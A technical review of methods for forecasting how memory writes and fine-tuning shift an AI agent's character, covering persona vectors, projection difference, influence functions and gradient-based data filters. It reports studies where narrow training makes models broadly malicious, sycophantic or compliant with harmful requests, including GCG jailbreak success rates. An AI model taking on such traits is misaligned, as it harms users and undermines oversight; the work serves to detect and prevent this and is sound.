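# Predicting character change in AI agents from memory writes and weight updates

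## What is predicted, and from which signals

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, to work through a task over many steps. Many agents now change as they work, by saving notes that later sessions read, editing the text that describes who they are, or going through further training on records of their own past work. Such changes can make an agent more capable, but they can also alter its character, for instance by making it more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user whether or not the user is right) or more willing to do harm. Predicting character change means estimating the effect on character before the change takes effect. In the main approach, researchers measure how far a piece of training data, or a saved memory, pushes the model's internal state along a direction that corresponds to a trait.

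### One agent, from lesson to weight update

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that goes through most of this cycle. It edits files and runs scripts for a user. After enough tasks fail, a language model reads the transcripts of those tasks and writes short instructions, for example to verify a file path before reading the file. The agent keeps these in a library. For each new task, a search selects the relevant ones and adds them to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A memory write is text that an agent saves and that can enter its context in a later session.

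Later the system trains the model itself. It collects transcripts from after the newest lessons took effect and scores them with a reward model. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This happens while the user is away: during set sleeping hours, after thirty minutes without keyboard or mouse input, or when Google Calendar shows a meeting. The new weights then replace the old ones, which makes this a continual weight update (further training of a model already in use, on data that arrives during use). On a benchmark of simulated workdays, the full cycle raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy from 21.4% to 40.6%. Scores are based on answers and files, so they wouldn't show a change of character.

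Now suppose the lesson concerned a person instead of a file path. A user grew annoyed at a correction, the task counted as a failure, and the new instruction is to accept the user's figures unless asked to check them. The agent becomes more deferential only when a search puts the instruction into its prompt. If the deferential transcripts then earn good scores, training may make the deference permanent, so that it appears even without the instruction. A forecast should come before the instruction enters the library or, failing that, before the training run.

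### Activations, gradients and adapters

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token and adds it to that token's vector from the previous layer. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in which an activation is a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training changes the weights, which can change the activations on any text. Adding a memory to the prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

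Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. For each example, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the token that came next. The gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to the weights, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The derivative with respect to an activation, called the activation gradient, likewise points opposite to the way the example pushes the model's internal state. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compare that push with a trait direction in *Shifting the Gradient*. A push along the trait direction amplifies the trait, and an opposite push weakens it. They note that training changes activations only indirectly, through the weights, so the gradient measures the pressure on activations rather than how they eventually change.

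MetaClaw trains with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheap. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W₀. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Together, the two matrices are called the adapter. An operator can keep the adapter in a separate file and load it on demand, or add it into the weights and subtract it later if a copy still exists.

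A small adapter can produce a large change in behaviour. *LoRA Without Regret*, a series of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning at the dataset sizes typical of post-training if the operator gets a few details right.

### Emergent misalignment

Reading the training data and removing whatever looks harmful is not enough. The best-known reason is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flawed task. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

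Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They did not see it after training on correct code, but they did after training on bad advice in eight fields. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also compared cartoonishly wrong advice with advice containing subtle technical errors, and the subtle version led to slightly more misalignment. Part of that gap may come from the grading, since models trained on the cartoonish version gave more absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned. But even if both versions caused equal misalignment, screening data by eye would be unreliable, because reviewers could miss the subtle errors.

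The size of the effect varies a lot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to prompts outside the training domain in 26.8% of cases after narrow medical training, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports, out of 1,344 answers each. For insecure code on the open model Qwen2.5-32B, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports 2.1% in the model's chat format and 4.8% in a plainer one, against roughly zero for secure code. Nghiem and colleagues trained four models on number sequences with evil associations, a dataset its creators had built to cause misalignment, but none of the four became misaligned. A forecast therefore can't rely on how sinister the data looks, since dull data can cause misalignment and sinister-looking data may not.

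### The persona vector recipe

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025, as a way to turn a trait described in words into a direction among the model's activations. Grant and colleagues restate the recipe, as do Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. For sycophancy it goes like this:

1. Write opposed prompts. One tells the model to flatter and agree, the other to be candid. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combine 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 responses per persona.
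2. Filter the responses. A judge, usually another language model, rates each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and only those that did what their prompt asked stay in. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair if the trait response scores at least 50 and its opposite scores below 50. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also drop incoherent text.
3. Run the surviving responses through the model, record the activations at each layer, and average them over the tokens of the response (not the prompt).
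4. Subtract the mean for the opposite responses from the mean for the trait responses. The difference is the persona vector for that layer.
5. Choose a layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* and Grant and colleagues both use layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28, while *Persona Matters* (2026) takes a layer at about half the model's depth.

Researchers often choose the layer by steering. They add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text, and look for a layer where the trait gets much stronger and the output stays coherent. Steering is also the main evidence that the vector captures the trait rather than an incidental feature of the prompts.

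The recipe is mechanical enough that *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, with five pairs of prompts for each. But a trait gets a vector only after somebody names it, so a forecast built this way cannot cover a trait that nobody listed. The details also differ between groups. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, read only the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A threshold set for one group's vectors is therefore meaningless for another's.

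Some evidence suggests that the directions are durable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and those vectors still steered the finished model. But the directions shifted considerably by the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the earliest and final vectors, where 1 would mean the same direction.

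### A projection in two dimensions

A projection is the dot product of an activation with a trait direction, which gives the activation's position along that direction. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. If the activations for sycophantic responses average (5, 4) and those for candid responses average (2, 0), the persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 1) then has the projection 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

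| | Activation | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of sycophantic responses | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Mean of candid responses | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Model before any update | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Model after update A | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Model after update B | (7, −2) | 2.6 |

Update A moves the model's activation most of the way toward the sycophantic mean. Update B moves it more than twice as far, but at a right angle to the sycophancy direction, so the projection doesn't change. The projection is useful because it ignores changes unrelated to sycophancy, but for the same reason it can't show whether B made the model cruel.

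Researchers can score training data by projecting a training response in the same way, then subtracting the projection of the response the model would have given on its own. The result is called the projection difference.

### Trait scores

A projection is a prediction only if it can be compared with some behaviour, which is usually measured by a trait score. Grant and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, ask the model 20 open-ended questions that tend to bring out the trait, and sample 10 responses to each. GPT-4.1-mini rates every response from 0 to 100 against a written rubric for the trait. Each rating is an average of the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that puts 70% probability on 80 and 30% on 90 gives a rating of 83. The trait score is the mean rating over all 200 responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.7 for "evil" after three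 passes through the most extreme of their "evil" datasets, and 0.0 after one pass through ordinary data.

Grant and colleagues repeated the scoring with a different judge, Llama-3.3-70B. The results kept the same order, but the absolute scores depended on the judge, so scores from papers that use different judges are not directly comparable. *Persona Vectors in Games* and *Persona Matters* use the same GPT-4.1-mini to filter the responses behind their vectors. If one judge both filters these responses and scores the outcome, a misreading of the trait would bias the prediction and the outcome in the same direction, making the forecast look better than it is. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings and found high agreement.

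Studies of emergent misalignment usually report a rate rather than a mean score. Nghiem and colleagues measure the share of responses that a judge rates below 30 out of 100 for alignment, and label a model dangerous if that share exceeds 6%.

### Three routes of change

The routes by which an agent's character can shift differ in how long they act and in how easily an operator can undo them.

Text retrieved into an agent's context affects only the tasks for which it is retrieved. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves skills from a library, so its behaviour changes as the library changes, even though its weights stay fixed. If the operator deletes an entry, its direct effect ends when the next session starts.

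Some agents keep a description of their own character in an identity file. This file is also text, but the agent loads it at every session, so one edited line can affect every task. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, rates such files as the easiest layer of an agent to inspect, since a person can read them, compare versions and restore an old one. However, restoring the file may not restore the agent. Tallam changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let it gather memories under the new version, and then put the old version back. A judge's score for the decisive trait was 2.0 in the untouched agent, 7.0 after the edit and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks and one model, so the exact figure means little. But it is hard to doubt that the remaining memories preserved the shift, because the agent's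 weights had never changed and deleting the memories as well would have put it back where it started.

Changed weights affect every response while they are loaded, and deleting the logs that the model trained on doesn't change them. To undo the change, the operator has to unload an adapter or go back to an older copy of the model, which also discards anything useful the model has learned since. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss by training a separate adapter of about 85 MB for each lesson. The agent loads the adapter whose original task most resembles the current one. A bad lesson in that system is rather like a bad memory, because it affects some tasks and the operator can remove it. More training can also repair a model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused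 by insecure code.

Some designs combine the routes. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) describes an agent that writes question-and-answer pairs about the session when its context fills up, and is immediately trained on them with LoRA. These pairs can include preferences and lessons learned. The memory write therefore also updates the weights, and deleting the text afterward does not undo that update.

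### What a forecast has to deliver

The signal has to arrive before the change. This excludes some otherwise impressive results. Nghiem and colleagues take projections on seven trait directions at regular points during fine-tuning and estimate from them how misaligned the model has become. Across 468 saved checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, their monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs it fired no later than the point at which behaviour crossed the 6% line. But it needs a checkpoint that training has already altered, so it is detection and not a forecast. (It is still useful to an operator who runs it before putting the new weights into service.)

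The activation gradient, by contrast, is available before any training. Grant and colleagues measured it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before fine-tuning. The "evil" data pushed activations toward the evil direction, and fine-tuning did make the model evil. The sycophancy data pushed activations very slightly away from the sycophantic direction, yet fine-tuning took the sycophancy score to 94.1, so a check based only on the gradient's sign would have approved that dataset.

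That miss shows why a forecast also needs a known error rate. Estimating that rate requires calibration, which means fitting the relation between projections and later behaviour on enough past cases to set a threshold. Even then, a single number may not be enough to predict behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues describe two runs of the same Llama model that had drifted equally far along the main axis of change but had misalignment rates of 4.0% and 29.2%.

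Even with a low false alarm rate, most alarms can be false if harmful changes are rare, as they presumably are in ordinary use. In that test, nearly half the checkpoints were dangerous. If only one memory write in 1,000 were harmful, and a forecast for memories had the same error rates (nobody has shown this), then out of 100,000 writes it would flag about 98 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. Roughly one alarm in 20 would be real.

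Finally, a forecast has to improve on reading the text or testing the behaviour. Reading takes little work but fails on material like insecure code or subtly bad advice. Testing a weight update requires the training run, then 200 answers and 200 judge ratings for every trait, so a reliable forecast from the data beforehand would save a lot of work. A memory entry is easier to test, because an operator can put it into the context, ask the same 200 questions and delete it if the scores go up, without training anything. For memory entries, a forecast from trait directions is worth having only if it takes less work than that test or catches harm that the test misses.

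## Scoring training data before the model learns from it

The way to forecast a weight update with the least compute is to score each training example before training starts. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed projection difference for this when they introduced persona vectors. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compared it with slower methods that use the gradient with respect to the weights, and showed how those methods reduce to projection difference through a series of simplifications. The information lost in each simplification helps explain where the faster scores later fail.

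### From influence functions to projection difference

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has settled at weights θ, where the average gradient over the training data is zero. Now give example z a small extra weight ε. Its gradient ∇L(z) pulls the weights away from θ until the pull of the other examples balances it:

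H Δθ + ε ∇L(z) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Solving for the shift gives Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z). If φ is a number that measures some behaviour, then its change per unit of extra weight is

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Usually φ is the loss on one test answer. If that answer is malicious, the examples that cause malice have negative influence, because they lower the loss on it. The formula simplifies by treating examples one at a time and by assuming that the loss has a single minimum, which is false for language models. Even for the rank-16 adapter described earlier, with its 131,072 numbers, H has about 17 billion entries, so Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC, which approximates H using much smaller matrices.

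They then replace the test loss with the activation along a trait direction v. If a is the activation on a test answer, φ becomes v·a:

influence of z on the trait = −∇(v·a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is Concept Influence, and a positive value now means that z strengthens the trait. It no longer uses the likelihood of the test answer's exact words, which is mostly an improvement. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence traced it to data about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. However, it no longer counts harm that doesn't lie along v.

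The next step sets H to the identity matrix. The Hessian records how strongly the rest of the training data resists each change in the weights, so without it every change counts as equally easy. The chain rule then splits what remains into parts:

−vᵀ J_test J_trainᵀ g

Here g is the activation gradient on the training example, and each J is the matrix of derivatives of one text's activation with respect to the weights. The cross-input kernel, M = J_test J_trainᵀ, converts a push on the training text's activation into a shift in the test text's activation.

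Setting M to the identity as well leaves −v·g. The test text has now dropped out entirely, and the formula assumes that a push on one text appears unchanged on every other. That is a strong assumption for emergent misalignment, where the whole puzzle is why training on code changes answers about something else. (The gradient check by Grant and colleagues stops at this point and takes the cosine between the activation gradient and the trait direction.)

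A gradient descent step moves the activation along −g, so an example strengthens the trait when v·g is negative. For example, if the sycophancy direction v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient g is (−2, −1), then v·g is −2.0. A step of size 0.1 moves the activation by (0.2, 0.1), which raises its projection onto v by 0.2. Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign when they introduce Concept Influence and arrive at v·g, which would rank the examples in reverse order. Their experimental results have the correct sign, so the error is presumably only in the write-up.

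To reach projection difference they replace the gradient with a difference between two activations. Training moves the model from the answer y′ that it would give now toward the answer y in the data, so −g should point roughly from a(y′) to a(y):

projection difference = v·[a(y) − a(y′)]

This step rests on an analogy, not a derivation. An activation averaged over a finished answer differs from the change that makes each next word more likely, and the two may not point in the same direction. The step avoids computing a gradient, but the model must write its own answer to every training prompt.

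The vector filter also avoids that work. It scores each example by v·a(y) alone, so the score doesn't account for what the model already does.

### A response the model would have given anyway

Suppose a dataset contains two examples, and the operator wants to know which will make the model more sycophantic. In one, a user asks for a warm wedding toast and the response is full of praise. In the other, a user claims that bills of $48 and $36 come to $74, and the response agrees. With the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), the scores might look like this:

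| Training example | Activation on the training response | Activation on the model's own response | Vector filter | Projection difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wedding toast | (5, 4) | (5.5, 3.5) | 6.2 | 6.2 − 6.1 = 0.1 |
| Agreeing with the wrong sum | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | 4.2 | 4.2 − 1.2 = 3.0 |

The vector filter flags the toast because praise projects strongly on the sycophancy direction. But the model would have written a similar toast itself, so it has little to learn from that example. The example with the uncorrected sum would change the model more, because the model would have corrected the sum on its own. Projection difference correctly ranks the sum example above the toast.

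### Ranking, removing and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four datasets: survey opinions, medical advice, code, and grade-school maths problems (GSM8K). Half the responses in each dataset were sound, and the other half contained conspiracy theories, dangerous medical advice, security holes or faulty reasoning. The team ranked the examples by each method, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, trained on the rest for one pass with LoRA, and measured the trait score for evil or sycophancy. If a ranking is right, removing the top should lower the trait score and removing the bottom should raise it.

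All the methods found examples that mattered. For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on the whole insecure-code mixture gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training only on the examples with the highest influence gave a score about ten times as high. Projection difference and the vector filter beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where flawed responses already sound rather like an evil assistant. But on GSM8K, projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. This fits the derivation, since bad arithmetic doesn't sound evil and so can affect the trait only through the shared weights, which these two methods leave out.

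The ranking of the methods changed with the trait and the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own answer singled out the examples that would add to the trait. On Llama, influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods that use a trait direction.

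| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples | Model it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector filter | 57 | Before fine-tuning |
| Projection difference | 142 | Before fine-tuning |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | After fine-tuning |
| Influence function | 1,161 | After fine-tuning |

The timings for the two gradient methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. For forecasting, though, the last column matters more than the timings. The gradient methods started from the fine-tuned model and used the answers that showed the trait most strongly as their test answers, so they had access to the outcome. An operator could have gotten a warning before training only from projection difference and the vector filter. Their results on opinions and medical advice are encouraging, given that they had no access to the outcome.

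Scores from Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter mostly correlate better with each other than projection difference and the vector filter do with influence functions. Sharing a trait direction apparently matters more to how well scores agree than sharing the gradient calculations. Projection difference and the vector filter take less compute, but they should not be treated as noisy estimates of the scores that take more, even though they are derived from them.

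Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of real conversations that people wrote and annotated, of which roughly 2–3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B-Base on all the English conversations raised its score on MTBench, a test of instruction following, from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter rated safest, the model still reached 67 on MTBench, and its evil score was only 0.8. The difference in evil scores is just 1.5 points on a scale of 100, and some of it may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

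### What reading the text would have caught

Half-flawed datasets make an easy test, because a method can do well just by telling flawed responses from sound ones. A text classifier may be enough for that. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad advice and rated the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content in text. The AUC, the probability that a method scores a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice, was 0.9998 for WildGuard and 0.9171 for influence scores. Filtering with WildGuard also changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with influence scores.

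Their main experiment, from September 2026, removes this shortcut. All 5,900 training examples are wrong career advice, and OLMo 3 7B gives misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on them. Paulo and colleagues then removed 20% of the data in different ways and retrained the model 12 times for each:

| 20% of the data removed | Misalignment rate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Random examples | about 45% |
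| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

So some bad examples do more damage than others, and how harmful an example looks is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Training on the tenth of the data with the highest influence scores gave a misalignment rate 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and training on the lowest-scoring tenth gave a rate 20 points below it. Why some examples matter more is unclear. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. However, Paulo and colleagues computed the scores from the model after it had become misaligned, so the study explains a change that had already happened and doesn't forecast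 one.

### Projection difference on harmless-looking data

Training data is harder for a classifier to screen when it contains nothing harmful, yet fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined Llama-3-8B after such training and found that its activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model had become more likely to comply with the harmful ones. They therefore compute a compliance direction from 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, using the layer where the two kinds of answer separate most cleanly. Before any fine-tuning, they score each training example by its projection difference along that direction.

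They test the ranking by training on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples and measuring the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. On DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests, Llama-3-8B starts at 12.75%. Training on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, raises the rate to 36.75%. Training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raises it to 63.75%, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring lowers it to 1.5%, making the model safer than it was before training. The text classifier Llama Guard is much worse at finding the dangerous examples. Training on its top 1,000 gives a rate of 43.75%, compared with 51.25% for the best filter based on weight gradients.

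Removing the worst examples from a larger dataset helps less than these extremes suggest. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples, which raised its attack success rate from 11% to 61.75%. After they removed the top-scoring 20%, training still raised it to 32.5%. For Llama-3-8B and Dolly, another instruction dataset, the rate was 60% after filtering and 79% without it. The score evidently ranks examples well, but an operator can't assume that what remains is safe. (Their comparison with gradient filters on Dolly needs caution. The published results for one of those filters are the same to the last digit for Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 on all three benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.)

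Zhang and colleagues also use a shortcut that lets projection difference run with almost as little compute as the vector filter. Instead of generating the model's own answer, they read the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts answering. To support this, they report correlations above 0.9 between the resulting scores and GPT-4's ratings of compliance, averaged over whole datasets. These correlations show that the score tracks how compliant the training responses are, but not that the last prompt token is a good substitute for the answer the model would have written, which the wedding toast example depends on entirely.

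A separate July 2026 method, also called *DataShield* (2026), can mask risky segments of a response from the training loss instead of deleting the whole example.

### Filters based on weight gradients

Gradient filters have mostly been slow, because each example needs a backward pass and produces a gradient with as many numbers as the trainable weights. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) speed this up with a method called SimpleLoRIF, which gives an example a high score if its gradient resembles the gradients of a chosen set of unsafe answers. It compresses each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 matrix by random projection, then keeps only the pair of vectors that best reproduces the matrix, which reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. It also ignores the Hessian and runs the backward pass only through the last four blocks of the network. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it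 processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

Reddy and colleagues first tried this on emergent misalignment, with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code. Their unsafe answers were malicious replies to non-coding questions, collected from models already fine-tuned on the insecure code. The score separated insecure from secure code with an AUC of 0.604 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 0.865 in Mistral-Small-24B, where 0.5 is chance. The Mistral result is striking because the two sets of code look alike and the unsafe answers contain no code.

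But both figures come from models that were already misaligned. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the test with the original models, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral. Only the results from the original models bear on forecasting, and these are close to chance, which is 0.5. With Mistral, the method would have ranked secure code as slightly more dangerous than insecure code. Other sizes of the original Qwen model did little better. The best AUC was 0.590, at 14 billion parameters. The gradient link between insecure code and malice seems to appear only after the training that misaligns the model.

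The same method also works as a forecast on a more direct problem, compliance with harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3, a large open fine-tuning dataset, against 43,469 unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers and called the remainder SafeTulu. The scores came from a small Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned on any of this data, so they were available before training. They then trained three other models and attacked them with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply.

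| Model | Attack success, all of Tulu 3 | Filtered by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge read each example and rated its safety, but removing the 20% it rated least safe had almost no effect. Here, a gradient computed beforehand worked better than reading the examples. Reddy and colleagues suggest that their two experiments differ in how indirectly the training data leads to the behavior. A general tendency to answer unsafe requests may look similar in many models, whereas how insecure code leads to malice depends on the particular model and its state. They measured only general safety, so it remains unknown whether the filter would work for a trait like sycophancy.

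Operators need more than a ranking of the examples, because the amount removed also matters. For the Llama model, attack success fell steadily to 30.33% as the share removed rose to 20%, but it was back up to 39% when 40% of the data was removed, slightly worse than with no filtering. Presumably the filter had started to remove examples that supported safety.

### Borrowing scores from another model

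If the informative scores appear only after training, an operator could train a cheaper model first and use its scores to filter the data for the real one. Paulo and colleagues tested something close to this with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's influence scores generally worked, but less well than using OLMo's own. For automotive advice, rank correlations between different models' scores were moderate, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model correlate at 0.75 to 0.85, so the differences between models aren't just noise. A model from the same family wasn't reliably the best substitute.

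A smaller study got a larger effect by scoring and filtering individual tokens. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) measured how much a finished adapter, which other researchers had trained on bad medical advice for Llama-3.1-8B, raised the probability of each token in the training responses. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 32% of the total increase. In Llama, these tokens over-represented words that expressed unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly", but not medical vocabulary. Masud and Parvez then trained a fresh 1-billion-parameter Llama on the same text but excluded the top 40% of tokens from the loss. It gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after normal training and 8.0% when they excluded random tokens.

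For the small model, these scores existed before training, so this is a kind of forecast. But it rests on one dataset and one run per condition, and the small model also learned less of the bad advice, which may explain part of the effect. If the result holds up, it suggests a weakness in projection difference, which averages activations over the whole response and dilutes a signal that a few words carry.

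Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, address a different problem, which is that researchers can find a direction only for a trait somebody has already named. They compared OLMo 2 before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. They computed the difference in activations between the old and new answers to each prompt in a sample, and between the accepted and rejected answers in each training pair. Grouping the prompts and pairs by similarity revealed a behaviour that nobody had been looking for. The trained model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

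Xiao and Aranguri averaged the activation differences for this behaviour to get a direction, then ranked all 378,341 pairs against it. Removing 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by about 62%, and swapping their accepted and rejected labels instead cut them by 78%. Ranking took 12 hours on an H100, compared with 128 for a gradient method that worked less well. The direction comes from a model that has already changed, so the behaviour is first detected after training, not predicted. But scoring the pairs requires only the model as it was before training, so an operator who already has the direction can check the next batch of data before training on it.

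Scores computed from the data alone also can't account for the training method. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt found that training a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA engaged its misalignment persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Projection difference would be the same in both cases, because it depends only on the data and the starting model.

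### When the data are the agent's own logs

These studies all use large datasets assembled in advance, whereas an agent like MetaClaw trains on its own recent transcripts, a few at a time. This is a problem for projection difference, which compares a training response with the one the model would have given. If the model itself wrote the training response under the same conditions, the two differ only by chance, so the score is close to zero regardless of how training then changes the model.

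The pressure comes instead from selection, because reinforcement learning strengthens transcripts that earned more reward than average and weakens the others. Forecasting its effect therefore requires checking whether the rewarded transcripts have higher projections on the trait. One way is to multiply each transcript's projection by its reward minus the average reward, then take the mean. Suppose four transcripts have sycophancy projections of 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the reward model gives the first two 0 and the last two 1. The average reward is 0.5, and the score is (−0.5 − 1 + 2 + 2.5) / 4 = 0.75. A positive score means training will favour sycophancy, even though the model wrote every word. None of these studies tests this score on an agent, but the accepted-minus-rejected difference that Xiao and Aranguri use follows the same logic.

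Retrieved memories further complicate the comparison. Suppose a retrieved memory put the instruction "accept the user's figures" in the agent's prompt when it wrote a transcript, and training then leaves that instruction out. The right comparison is with the answer the model would give without the instruction. Otherwise, projection difference misses the deference that training would make permanent.

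The usual way of filtering, which removes a fixed percentage of examples, also works poorly on small batches. A rule that removes the top-scoring 20% will remove 10 of 50 transcripts even if all 50 are harmless, and will keep 40 even if all are harmful. The operator needs a fixed threshold instead, which means calibrating the score against past updates. The average score is also noisier in a small batch. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the mean is about 0.03 for 6,000 examples but about 0.45 for 20, which could easily obscure a small shift toward a trait.

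Long transcripts are also hard to score, because one deferential reply in forty turns barely changes the average activation. Scoring each turn separately, with the earlier turns as the prompt, would avoid this, but the model would have to generate an alternative reply for every turn.

Reddy and colleagues suggest screening new tool-use data before adding it to a training mixture. In a subset of Tulu 3 where a model solves maths problems by running Python, their filter removed examples containing an error message at 1.71 times the subset's average rate. They stress that this is only a correlation, and nobody has shown that such examples make a model less safe. In a typical removed example, the model's first attempt fails, and it notices the error and carries on. Agent logs contain many failed commands, so an operator who applied this filter to them might remove much of the material from which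 the agent learns to recover from mistakes.

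## Reading the gradient along a trait direction

An operator can directly compute how training on a text would push the model's activations along a trait direction, a quantity that projection difference approximates. Grant and colleagues measure this push on the model before training, without needing the model to write its own answer for comparison. They use the measure to study how two methods of protecting a model during training work. Most of the evidence for its predictive value therefore concerns whether a protection will succeed, not whether a dataset will do harm.

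### The gradient cosine

For each token t of a training text, let hₜ be the activation at the chosen layer and L the loss on the whole text. If training could move hₜ directly, it would move it along −∂L/∂hₜ. The gradient cosine measures how closely that direction agrees with the persona vector v:

Cₜ = cos(−∂L/∂hₜ, v)

Grant and colleagues average Cₜ over the tokens after the prompt, usually across 200 training texts. A positive average predicts a stronger trait, a negative average predicts a weaker one, and zero predicts no change, at least from pushes along this direction.

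The sign also has a more concrete meaning. Suppose someone adds a small multiple of the persona vector, εv, to the activation at every token. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ)·v

Roughly, a positive reading means that the model would predict the data better, with lower loss, if it were slightly more evil. The summed push on the activations is then toward evil. On the most extreme "evil" dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted the text best at ε = 0.75, and the gradient cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75.

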